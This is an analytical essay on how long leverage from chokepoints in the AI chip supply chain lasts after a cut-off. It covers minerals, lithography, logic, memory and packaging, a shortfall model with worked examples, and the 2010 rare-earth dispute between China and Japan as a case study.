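# How long leverage from AI supply-chain chokepoints lasts

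## What a chokepoint is and who holds the ones that AI depends on

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that buyers cannot quickly go elsewhere. Its holder is the state or group of states that can stop the supply. The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips, and few firms in few countries have the materials, machines and skills to make them. One Dutch company sells the machines that print the finest circuits, one Taiwanese company makes most of the leading processors, and three companies make the memory that sits beside those processors. Chinese plants refine most of the world's supply of several metals that the whole chain needs. The United States and China have both used chokepoints against each other since 2022, and researchers who draft international agreements on AI want to use them for enforcement. Whether that would work depends largely on how long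 the chokepoints last.

In 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat and a Japanese coast guard ship collided near disputed islands, China stopped selling Japan rare earths, a family of 17 metallic elements used mainly in strong magnets. China never announced a ban. Japan bought more than 90% of its rare-earth imports from China at the time, according to *Chained to China* by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. In the terms used here, China was the holder, Japan was the target, and the halt in shipments was a cut-off. China's leverage was the cost it could impose on Japan at that moment by withholding the metals.

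Japan released the boat's captain, then put 100 billion yen (about $1.2 billion) into mines in other countries, a stockpile, and technology for recycling rare earths, replacing them or using less of them. All of these except the stockpile, which only delays a shortage, are forms of substitution, meaning anything that lets a target do without the holder's supply. The effort worked slowly and only in part, and fifteen years later China still supplied about 60% of Japan's rare earths.

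Whether a supplier is a chokepoint depends on more than its market share. USCC lists six conditions under which a dependence becomes dangerous: the buyer relies heavily on the supplier, the product has no easy substitute, there is no other seller (or only sellers whom the chokepoint's holder can intimidate), the product matters to an important industry, other producers cannot raise output quickly, and buyers have trouble storing the product. The last two conditions concern time, and they probably deserve more attention than they get. A supplier with 50% of a market gives its government a good deal of leverage if nobody can add a plant for five years, whereas even a 90% share gives little if rivals can expand within six months.

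### From refined metal to data centre

The chain starts with refined materials. China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a layer-by-layer comparison of the Chinese and allied technology industries. Its share of germanium, which is used in the core of optical fibre, is about 79%. For gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) put China's share of primary low-purity production at 99%. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan made primary gallium until the 2010s, so people outside China know how to produce it, though the plants are gone.

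Rare-earth ores contain many of the 17 elements mixed together, and the elements are so alike that ordinary refining cannot separate them. Separation is the chemical step that splits the mixture into pure single oxides, usually by running a solution through a long series of tanks, each of which shifts the proportions slightly. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. China's control is strongest over the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, which makers add to magnets to improve their performance. AI needs these magnets indirectly, in chipmaking tools and data-centre equipment. A new mine outside China therefore does little unless somebody also builds the plants to process the ore and make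 the magnets. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* extends this point to silicon wafers and other intermediate goods.

Manufacturing equipment comes next, and on this step the holders sit on the other side. A chip plant, or fab, builds a chip layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer a lithography machine projects light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a machine can print:

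CD = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is CD = k₁λ/NA, where CD is the feature size, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how much light the optics gather, and k₁ is a factor for the quality of the process. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light. Immersion DUV adds a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. With k₁ at 0.3, the smallest feature is roughly 43 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and mirrors with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nm at the same k₁.

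Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing a node and name it in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 2 nm. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer node. Immersion DUV can reach about 7 nm if the fab prints a single layer in several passes, each adding lines between those already printed. Every extra pass adds masks, time and chances for error, which tends to lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. EUV prints most such layers in one pass. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only manufacturer of EUV systems (ASML, *Annual Report 2025*). Supply is most concentrated in lithography, but American, Japanese and European firms also lead in most other chipmaking tools. Rhodium Group estimates that foreign suppliers still have about three quarters of the equipment market in China. Chinese fabs also need spare parts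 and servicing from these suppliers for the machines already installed.

A logic fab uses these tools to make the processor itself. TSMC of Taiwan had 75% of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). Other estimates of TSMC's share differ mostly because they measure different markets. Zeng (2026), of the market researcher IDC, expects 44% for 2026 in a wider market that includes firms making their own designs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC at about 90% of output at the most advanced nodes. The share at the most advanced nodes is the relevant one for AI, because a buyer of leading processors cannot use a fab that makes car chips.

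Processors spend much of their time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, reduces the wait. Only three firms sell it in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, had reached 10% of the market for ordinary memory (DRAM) but did not appear in the HBM ranking.

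Packaging joins the processor to stacks of memory. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which carries far more connections than a normal circuit board could. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, finds no alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield.

These last three steps differ in how much of their capacity already goes to AI. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, by Epoch AI's estimate. An AI firm short of logic wafers can therefore outbid a phone maker, but one short of HBM has hardly anyone to outbid except other AI firms. The shortage also means that cutting off a customer costs the holder little in lost sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows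 that when US export controls closed the Chinese market for HBM, demand from American designers absorbed the supply.

The finished package goes onto a circuit board, into a server and then into a data centre. China makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards. USCC regards this as real and growing leverage but sees practical barriers to using it. Judged by share of production alone, circuit boards are the weakest chokepoint in the chain.

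| Step | Leading suppliers | Governments able to stop supply |
|---|---|---|
| Refined materials | China: 91% of refined magnet rare earths (2024), 99% of primary gallium | China |
| EUV lithography | ASML: 100% | Netherlands, United States |
| Advanced logic | TSMC: about 90% | Taiwan, United States |
| HBM | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: no rival of similar scale | Taiwan, United States |
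| Circuit boards | China: about half | China |

The United States appears in rows where it makes little or nothing because its export rules also cover foreign goods that depend on American technology. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would use those rules to make the Netherlands and Japan restrict the servicing of controlled tools in Chinese fabs. China has started to write similar rules. In October 2025 it announced a licence requirement for foreign-made magnets and products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium, but a trade truce the following month suspended the requirement for a year.

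### Chokepoints as a means of enforcement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed treaty to limit AI development. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and track AI chips from production onwards. It would respond to states that stay outside or cheat with sanctions and with export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, and would hold disruption of the offending project in reserve.

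The concentration of the supply chain makes this look feasible. Fewer than 20 fabs matter for AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so inspectors could watch them all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares the chip supply chain with nuclear controls. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip chain have only one. The article predicts that this concentration will last for the foreseeable future, since the chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. It also acknowledges that denying states access gives them a reason to build their own supply chains. That incentive makes the prediction less certain, because the chain became so concentrated while most buyers could assume that sellers would keep selling,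 and a cut-off, or even a credible threat of one, removes that assumption.

A second difficulty is that the violator may hold a chokepoint too. A small state that holds none would be easier to pressure. If China broke the agreement, the other parties could withhold lithography machines, HBM and advanced processors, but China could withhold rare earths, gallium and germanium in return. If the United States broke it, China could withhold the same minerals, but the chip chokepoints would help only if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea were willing to act against an ally whose technology they use.

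China has already retaliated in this way. On 3 December 2024, one day after new American chip controls, it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) describes China as applying pressure upstream in the supply chain, through minerals, and the United States as applying it downstream, through technology. When China began requiring export licences for seven heavy rare earths in April 2025, exports fell sharply within weeks, and some carmakers outside China had to stop production temporarily. Losing access to AI chips does harm more slowly, because the chips already in data centres keep running and the target falls behind as its rivals add more.

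Leverage over minerals and leverage over chips also fade at different speeds. The Carnegie Endowment judges China's mineral position to be strong but potentially eroding, because each use of it pushes buyers to accept higher costs and diversify. Other countries know at least roughly how to refine these metals, but they mostly lack equipment, trained staff and prices high enough to keep a plant in business. A country cut off from EUV machines has to master a technology that only one company has brought to market. This suggests that leverage over chips should last longer, although mines and refineries are also slow to build, and a determined state may accept costs that no private firm would.

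### Prototype, product and sufficient output

Claims that a country has "broken" a chokepoint often confuse three dates: when it has a working prototype, when it sells its first commercial product, and when its output covers demand. A prototype shows that the thing can be made at least once. For a commercial product, a customer has tested it, accepted it for regular production (which the industry calls qualification) and paid for it. Leverage ends only near the third date, because until then the holder can still cause a shortfall, which is the demand left unmet after the target has used its stocks, evaded the controls, economised and bought from others.

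ASML introduced its current EUV platform in 2013 and took until 2018 to ship the first system for high-volume manufacturing. It shipped the first production-ready model of the next generation, which has a larger numerical aperture of 0.55, in April 2025. By the end of that year customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on machines of this generation, but ASML still did not expect it to start supporting high-volume manufacturing until 2027. ASML took this long even though it is the most experienced maker in the field, with unrestricted access to suppliers and eager customers. Reported Chinese EUV prototypes are at a stage comparable to ASML's in 2013, and CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) describes them as most likely far from reliable tools.

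Huawei's Ascend processors show the gap between the second date and the third. They are commercial products that Chinese firms already use, but it is uncertain how many China can make. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 China could make enough processor dies for about 1.2 million Ascend chips if yields are poor and AI gets a quarter of the country's 7 nm capacity, or for more than 6 million if yield and allocation both reach 50%. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its much stronger Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. Rhodium's estimates count only processor dies, and each die also needs HBM, which China cannot yet make at scale. Because the scarcest component limits the output of finished chips, a target can pass the third date in logic and remain just as exposed through memory.

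A target that can meet half of its demand for chips will supply its most urgent uses first. A holder that wants to deny chips to the target's army will therefore probably lose that ability years before it loses the ability to limit the target's total computing power. Enforcing a cap on AI training is closer to limiting total computing power, so the more relevant date is when the target can produce enough to meet all of its demand.

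The date when a new supplier could meet demand also gets later as demand grows. By Epoch AI's count, the four big American designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Measured by spending, a new supplier able to meet all of their 2024 demand would have covered only about 42% of their 2025 demand.

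## How leverage rises and fades after a cut-off

A cut-off usually does little harm on its first day, because the target has stocks and can still buy from traders in other countries. The harm grows as the stocks run out, then shrinks as new supply arrives.

### Six responses, in the order in which they usually work

A target will probably begin several responses at once, but they produce results at different times. Stocks help immediately and last from a few weeks to about a year, depending on the good and on how much warning buyers had. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026), which compares Chinese leverage over rare earths with American leverage over chips, reports that the US Defense Logistics Agency has enough rare-earth oxides and alloys to sustain some defence production for several months. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's worth of rare earths and magnets. A chokepoint holder can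 keep such stocks small if it plans ahead. Gerard DiPippo of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group says in Trivium China's podcast episode *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* that China's export licences do this, because foreign companies have to disclose what they need when they apply and officials can then tell a normal order from an attempt to stockpile.

Evasion through third countries usually follows within months, once middlemen set up shell companies and find willing sellers. A Center for a New American Security working paper cited by Camba estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI processors into China in 2024. The median estimate of 140,000 would equal only 6–10% of China's AI computing capacity. Enforcement is the main obstacle to evasion. Evasion doesn't give the target production capacity of its own, so the benefit ends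 whenever the chokepoint's holder closes the route.

Using less of a restricted input takes somewhat longer. Firms can drop their least valuable uses within weeks. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent have postponed major training runs because they lack processors, according to Camba. Redesigning a product to need less of an input tends to take a year or two, and sometimes no other input will work. Even where another chip could in theory replace the original, buyers may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers first, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

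Existing rival suppliers already have permits, staff and customers, and can often add capacity in one to three years. Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues (2025), in *These Materials Could Cripple America's Defense Industrial Base*, estimate 12 to 36 months for making graphite battery anodes at existing industrial sites. Rivals often hold back because a firm that expands during a cut-off may go bankrupt when the holder resumes cheap sales. For this reason, the US Department of Defense gave the rare-earth company MP Materials a ten-year price floor in 2025.

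Entirely new plants take longer still. Amoah and colleagues estimate 24 to 48 months for a complete chain from graphite mine to anode, and about the same for titanium. Customers must also qualify the output. For the tools that grow thin crystal layers on semiconductor wafers, qualification alone takes 18 to 30 months. These estimates assume generous public funding, which Amoah and colleagues advocate, so they are probably closer to the best case than the average. Camba expects the new rare-earth projects outside China to reach planned capacity only by the early 2030s, if at all.

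The target's slowest response is to develop technology it has never had, which can take a decade or more. Money helps less here, because the target needs knowledge that exists mainly inside foreign firms. Chinese telecoms and electric-car companies gained much of their expertise from foreign companies that produced in China. Camba argues that the United States uses chip controls to prevent this kind of learning from happening again.

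### The shortfall formula and a worked example

These responses fit into one formula. In any month t after the cut-off,

S(t) = D(t) − R(t) − E(t) − C(t) − O(t)

where S is the shortfall, D is demand, R is stock released, E is evasion, C is savings (conservation), and O is supply from anyone other than the holder, including the target's own new plants. If the result is negative, the shortfall is zero.

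In an invented example, a target needs 100 units a month and used to buy 90 of them from the holder. It has 270 units in stock. Evasion brings in 15 units a month from the start. Savings reach 10 units a month at month 12 and 20 at month 24. New plants supply 25 units a month from month 30 and a total of 60 a month from month 48. For simplicity, savings and plant output rise only in those months.

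| Months after the cut-off | Stock released | Evasion | Savings | Other supply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.6 | 75 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3.6 to 12 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 75 |
| 12 to 24 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 65 |
| 24 to 30 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 55 |
| 30 to 48 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| From 48 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 70 | 0 |

Leverage starts low, peaks between about month 4 and month 12, and then declines. Over the four years the target goes without 2,280 units, nearly half of what it wanted. The damage probably falls faster than the shortfall, because buyers give up their least valuable uses first. A shortfall of 75 would then do more than two and a half times the damage of a shortfall of 30. The target's government can make the same calculation and might concede while its warehouses are still full.

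The outcome is much more sensitive to some assumptions than to others:

| Case | Shortage starts | Peak shortfall | Shortage ends | Units missing by month 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Month 3.6 | 75 | Month 48 | 2,280 |
| Stock doubled to 540 | Month 7.2 | 75 | Month 48 | 2,010 |
| Plants two years late | Month 3.6 | 75 | Month 72 | 3,600 |
| No evasion | Month 3 | 90 | After month 72 | 3,240 |
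| Plants begun two years before the cut-off | Month 3.6 | 75 | Month 24 | 960 |

Doubling the stock delays the shortage by less than four months and reduces the total shortage by 12%. A two-year delay in opening the plants increases the total by 58%. To make up for that delay with stock alone, the target would have needed another 1,320 units, about 15 months of the holder's former deliveries. Stocks allow more time for negotiation, but when the shortage ends depends on the plants. Evasion supplies only 15 units a month, but without it the target would still be 10 units short every month after all its plants had opened.

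Constant demand is the least realistic assumption for AI hardware. If demand grew by just one unit a month, the shortfall would be 79 units at month 24, higher than at the start, and 43 units at month 48, when the shortage ends under constant demand.

### Difficulty of adjustment as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country that can interrupt trade has power over its partner to the extent that the partner would struggle to replace that trade, for instance because workers and machines cannot easily move to other uses. He advised small countries to avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power.

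Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in an input's relative price reduces the relative quantity buyers use by about 2%. The elasticity is low in the short run, because a factory's recipes, machines and contracts are already set. It is higher in the long run, after firms have had time to redesign products and qualify other suppliers.

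Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, build a measure of power on this idea. They define a holder's power over a target as the profit that the target's firms would lose without the holder's inputs, after rearranging their purchases as well as they can. The main building block is the price of a basket of foreign inputs. If the holder supplies a share ω of the basket and withholds it, the price of the basket rises by a factor of

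(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where σ, which must be above 1, is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers in different countries. For goods, Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6. Withholding 90% of the basket then raises its price by a factor of about 1.6, and withholding 99% by a factor of about 2.5. If σ were only 2 in the first months, withholding 90% would raise the price tenfold. Leverage can therefore fall a long way while the holder's market share stays the same, simply because buyers have had time to adapt.

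The formula also implies that the last few percentage points of control matter most. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a target could shed much of a holder's power with a small amount of diversification. This is more optimistic than the worked example, in which 25 units of new supply remove only 25 units of shortfall, because their estimates treat the target as too small to affect world prices. It can therefore buy whatever it wants from the remaining suppliers. That seems reasonable for a mid-sized importer but doubtful for China or the United States, whose demand could exceed everything that the remaining suppliers make. The estimates also describe a medium run of unspecified length, so they give the size of a holder's power but not when it changes. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) models how pressure passes through a target's domestic politics, and how that changes once the target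 reacts.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces such concentrated supply chains to ordinary commercial motives. Large suppliers have lower costs, firms at the centre of a network learn faster, and newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections. Once a hub exists, a state with legal authority over it can cut others off, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect, or observe what passes through it, which it calls the panopticon effect. China's export licences let it do both. The state also needs suitable laws and agencies. The European Union has had trouble using its authority over SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging network for banks, because its members must first agree.

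Farrell and Newman expect these hubs to resist change in the short to medium term, but their detailed cases are bank messaging and the internet, where users need to be on the same network as everyone else. A buyer of memory chips that switches suppliers loses little if other buyers stay with the old one. Hardware production is concentrated more because of scale, experience and software, which a determined state can try to reproduce without persuading others to switch. Hardware chokepoints may therefore be politically easier to break than financial ones, although the engineering is harder.

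### Why the clock starts with the threat

A target can build alternatives before the cut-off. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, governments anticipate coercion and choose their industrial and trade policies before the holder makes its demands. In a simplified version with financial services, every country ends up abandoning the holder's system altogether. In *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), countries similarly make their long-run adjustments before a rival threatens a trade crisis.

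In practice, governments have rethought their dependence even when a cut-off was soon reversed or only threatened. According to Farrell and Newman, the US move to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from its supply chains in 2018 appears to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its general reliance on foreign chipmakers. The United States soon relented. After the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, and the threat alone led Russian officials to look for other ways to make payments.

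The last row of the second table shows the effect of two years of warning. If the target starts building its plants when the threat is made and nothing else changes, the shortage ends at month 24 instead of month 48, and the total shortfall drops by 58%. If the target also uses the time to double its stock, the total shortfall is only 690 units, less than a third of the original.

A surprise cut-off preserves the most leverage, but it cannot deter a state that did not know it was coming. An AI agreement would have to announce its sanctions to deter violations, so every potential violator could start preparing for a cut-off when states signed the agreement, and perhaps earlier, when negotiations made one likely.

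But a warning may not lead to much action. Governments knew for years that China dominated mineral refining, and Camba points out that cheap, reliable imports weakened their efforts to build alternatives. Private firms are especially unlikely to spend billions on a plant that would be profitable only if an unlikely threat came true. A state that seriously expects to break an agreement is more likely to spend the money, and that is the state the sanctions are supposed to deter.

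### One missing component

The worked example treats the input as a single good, but an AI processor needs logic, memory and packaging together. None of them can stand in for another, so the elasticity of substitution between them is close to zero. The number of finished chips is then

output = min(logic, memory, packaging)

with each component counted by the number of chips it would be enough for. A target that can make 90% of the logic it needs, 80% of the packaging and 15% of the memory can finish only 15% of its chips. Doubling its logic capacity would add nothing. The target escapes only when it has replaced the slowest component, although with a single gap left it can concentrate its money, stocks and smuggling there.

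The missing component can be obscure. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a lithography machine exposes, comes mostly from Japan. Urbanomics' *Countering China's weaponisation of its manufacturing dominance* puts China's own production of one type at about 5% of its demand. Fabs use that type for chips of 110 to 180 nm, several generations behind the leading edge.

Buyers of Chinese minerals have the same problem. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened after China's 2010 dispute with Japan, and by 2020 it supplied around 15% of the world's rare-earth oxide, but most of its concentrate went to China for processing, as Klimek (2025) notes. Australia now recovers some gallium as a by-product, yet Cory Combs of Trivium China knows of hardly any large producers outside China that can turn it into the gallium nitride substrates that chipmakers use. Attempts to fix one step can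 also make another worse, and Rhodium Group warns that price floors for minerals raise costs for the manufacturers who buy them, which could increase overall dependence on China.

New chokepoints may also appear while old ones fade. DiPippo and a co-author found about 300 categories of intermediate goods in which China has half the world market by both value and volume, and the number has grown rapidly since 2022. DiPippo doubts that restricting any of them would cost China as little as restricting critical minerals. Combs values China's whole rare-earth industry at $1 billion to $2 billion, while its battery exports are worth more than $60 billion a year. A ban on battery exports would therefore cost China far more than a ban on rare-earth exports.

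### Estimates of replacement time

Published comparisons of chokepoints tend to rank them by importance or difficulty, and only sometimes by time. *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) combines network analysis with machine learning to identify the exporting countries that would be hardest to replace. It warns that trade data record buyers' past choices, and that a buyer may stay with a supplier out of habit even though others are available. This warning applies to most such work.

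Amoah and colleagues score materials from 0 to 12 on their importance to American defence and on China's leverage over them. Gallium, battery chemicals, tungsten and graphite are in the first tier, and titanium, germanium, antimony and several others are in the second. The estimated times for easing dependence do not follow this order, so a shortage can evidently be very damaging without lasting very long. Second-tier titanium would take 24 to 48 months, whereas recycling contracts could ease dependence on first-tier tungsten in 18 to 30 months, although new mines would take longer.

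Urbanomics, an economics blog, charts Western levers over China by how much each would hurt and how long China would need to replace it. The chart lists EUV lithography and leading-edge chip manufacturing as the most durable, at a decade or more. Losing access to AI chips, chip-design software or jet engines would also hurt, but China could replace them sooner because the state is spending heavily on substitutes. Urbanomics does not explain how it estimated the times, so the chart is best read as informed opinion.

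Camba and DiPippo differ over China's leverage from minerals, but they seem largely to agree on its timing. Camba calls the rare-earth chokepoint a "single-use weapon" whose force is greatest at the start, but does not expect alternative projects to run at planned capacity before the early 2030s. DiPippo expects critical minerals to give China considerable leverage for at least five years.

Camba argues that leverage over chips grows with use, because Chinese purchases of permitted, weaker American chips pay for research on the next generation. This could be true of partial controls, but a complete cut-off would end those purchases. A better reason to expect chip leverage to last is that the technology keeps improving. If China needs five years to match a current processor, its competitors will by then be using considerably better ones, so part of the shortfall will remain even if its new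 plants open on time.

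## What past cut-offs show about the speed of substitution

Researchers have studied China's 2010 restriction of rare-earth exports more closely than any other cut-off. In July China reduced its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, which affected buyers in every country. After the collision in September, it also stopped shipments to Japan. The stoppage lasted nearly two months, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012), whereas the quotas stayed in place until 2015.

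Chinese officials denied stopping exports, and *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* questions whether there was a ban. Japanese customs data show no obvious pattern, but Japan buys so little rare earth by weight that one small ship with a partly smuggled cargo could hide a gap in official deliveries. Traders' testimony is more persuasive. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018) cites a Japanese government survey from October 2010 in which all 31 responding firms that traded rare earths reported trouble importing them. According to ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, an executive in China told the newspaper Asahi that customs officials had ordered a halt to exports until 29 September.

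*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that world prices rose about 10-fold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium. Prices peaked in mid to late 2011, more than half a year after shipments to Japan resumed, so the worldwide quotas and the rush to stockpile probably raised prices more than the stoppage did.

Prices then fell over several years. Alfaro and colleagues attribute this mainly to China relaxing its limits, and partly to new foreign producers and to users finding ways to need less. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because China kept its quotas at roughly the 2010 level through 2014, long after prices had begun to fall. Vekasi also notes that importers came closest to using up the quota in 2010. Lower demand, smuggling and an end to hoarding probably explain much of the early decline.

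### How Japan avoided most of the harm

Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, treat the episode as a best case for the holder of the chokepoint, because China dominated production and Japan was a major buyer with few alternatives. They nevertheless conclude that Japan adjusted well enough to avoid most of the harm. They argue that the harm to a target depends on how concentrated the supply and the target's own demand are, and on how easily its users can change what they buy.

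Some Chinese exporters quickly began evading the country's export quotas on rare earths. *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (Gholz, 2014), a Council on Foreign Relations report, describes how some smuggled rare earths out of the country, while others mixed them with a little of another metal and sold the result as an alloy, which the quotas did not cover. China extended the quotas to iron alloys in May 2011, about ten months after the big quota cut.

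Users also cut their use of rare earths in ways that had not been worth the trouble at the old prices. Some oil refiners gave up rare-earth catalysts and accepted slightly lower output. Some makers of high-end glass switched from cerium oxide to other polishing powders, such as zirconium compounds, according to Ifri-CIGS (2012). Hitachi Metals developed motor magnets that needed less dysprosium. Japan's industry ministry encouraged such efforts with about 42 billion yen ($513 million) in subsidies. Of the 160 projects that qualified, Vekasi counts 65 for using less or finding substitutes, 62 for recycling and only seven for new sources of supply. Demand for some rare earths did not recover when prices fell, but these efforts were only part of the reason. LED lighting, for instance, was replacing the fluorescent lamps that used yttrium.

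Stocks helped less than the worked example in the previous section suggests. Many firms held stocks but refused to release them because they feared they could not buy more. Santoku, a Japanese processor, held a year's supply of recyclable magnet waste, and during the crisis its customers asked it to hold two. Firms were adding to demand when supply was tightest, so the term for released stocks in the shortfall formula had become negative. New mines contributed little in the first two years.

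This is good evidence of how firms adjust but weak evidence of how much a long cut-off would cost, because the stoppage was so short. Gholz and Hughes acknowledge that China may never have committed itself to the embargo. Japan also released the boat's captain within days of the first reports, before any factory could have run out of material. If the embargo influenced that decision, it did so because Japan feared a shortage. China gained nothing in the larger dispute over who owns the islands, and in 2012 Japan's government bought several of them from a private owner.

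### Patents, exports and productivity

Alfaro and colleagues looked for the same kind of adjustment in data from the 50 largest economies between 2002 and 2018. They first measured how exposed each manufacturing industry was:

exposure of industry s = Σₑ (requirement of s for element e × difficulty of replacing e)

The requirement includes rare earths in parts the industry buys from others. It is calculated by multiplying American data on the rare-earth content of products by prices. Experts score the difficulty of replacement from 0 (perfect substitutes exist) to 100 (none exist). If two industries use equal amounts, one that needs dysprosium for motor magnets therefore counts as more exposed than one that needs rare earths for a type of battery that lithium-ion cells can replace.

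A language model sorted rare-earth patents by industry and identified those for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. Outside China, an industry with exposure one standard deviation higher had 7.4% more of these patents after the 2010 shock, relative to less exposed industries. This figure compares industries and does not measure how much rare-earth patenting grew overall. In China, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

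Exports from the more exposed industries outside China also grew faster, by 0.35 percentage points a year per standard deviation of exposure. The effect on exports was large in Japan, but the estimate for the United States alone was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Productivity in Japan grew 0.5 percentage points a year faster per standard deviation of exposure, according to Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues in *When supply shocks to essential inputs spur innovation*.

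Alfaro and colleagues provide good evidence that scarcity drove the surge in rare-earth patents, although growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines could have produced a similar pattern. They control for subsidies, foreign demand and each industry's total patenting, and they point out that the surge disappeared after 2015, when China had lifted its restrictions. The timing also suggests that firms stopped looking for substitutes once they could buy from China again.

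The paper estimates the total cost using a model of world trade in which firms can direct research towards saving either rare earths or labour. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is below 1, a higher price for rare earths raises their share of costs, so inventions that save them become more profitable. The estimated elasticity ranges from 0.77 for transport equipment to 1.39 for textiles. The model treats China's restrictions as an export tax that makes rare earths three times as expensive abroad as in China.

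| | Change in consumption with innovation | Change with technology held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | −0.021% | −0.076% |
| Japan | −0.012% | −0.047% |
| United States | −0.009% | −0.039% |
| China | +0.030% | +0.120% |

Innovation removes about three quarters of the foreign losses. Alfaro and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that technological adjustment "offsets welfare losses", which is a somewhat stronger claim than these figures from the March 2026 revision support. The losses are tiny even without innovation, because rare earths are such a small part of the economy's costs.

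The model has three limitations for judging leverage. It compares the world before and after adjustment, so it doesn't estimate how many years adjustment takes. It also assumes that firms can substitute smoothly between rare earths and labour, whereas a car plant without magnets may have to stop production. Finally, its exposure measure covers only five elements, of which dysprosium is the only heavy rare earth. It leaves out terbium and yttrium, two of the elements China restricted in 2025.

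### How cheap supply brings leverage back

A plant that would pay for itself on average can still go bankrupt before the first cut-off. In an invented example, a plant outside China can produce a metal for $30 a kilogram. Chinese producers normally sell it for $20, and the price rises to $200 in any year with a cut-off. If each year has a 10% chance of a cut-off, the average price is $38, so the plant is worth building. But its owner loses money in every normal year. With enough cash for three such years, the plant has only a 27% chance of surviving until the first cut-off. With enough for ten, the chance is 65%. If the plant closes, buyers depend on China again, and a new cut-off works about as well as the previous one.

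Something like this happened to Molycorp, the American company that owned the Mountain Pass mine. When prices were high, it borrowed heavily to rebuild the mine and its processing plant, but the site never reached its planned output. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in June 2015, a few months after China dropped its quotas. Mountain Pass resumed operations in 2018 under a new owner, MP Materials, which had a Chinese rare-earth company as a minority shareholder.

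Lynas, an Australian company with a separation plant in Malaysia, had to sell at the same low prices and also came close to failing. The main difference was its lender. In 2011 Japan's state resources agency and the trading house Sojitz provided $250 million in loans and equity in return for long-term supplies to Japan. When Lynas struggled to repay, the Japanese side postponed payments and lowered the interest rate. Japan's government had more reason to do this than a commercial lender would have had, because it was paying partly for a second supplier. Its support gave Lynas enough cash to get through the equivalent of the normal years in the example.

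Even this success was slow. The Malaysian government had approved the plant in 2007, three years before the crisis, and it began to produce light rare-earth oxides in 2013. Lynas did not separate heavy rare earths there until 2025, and China still dominated that step.

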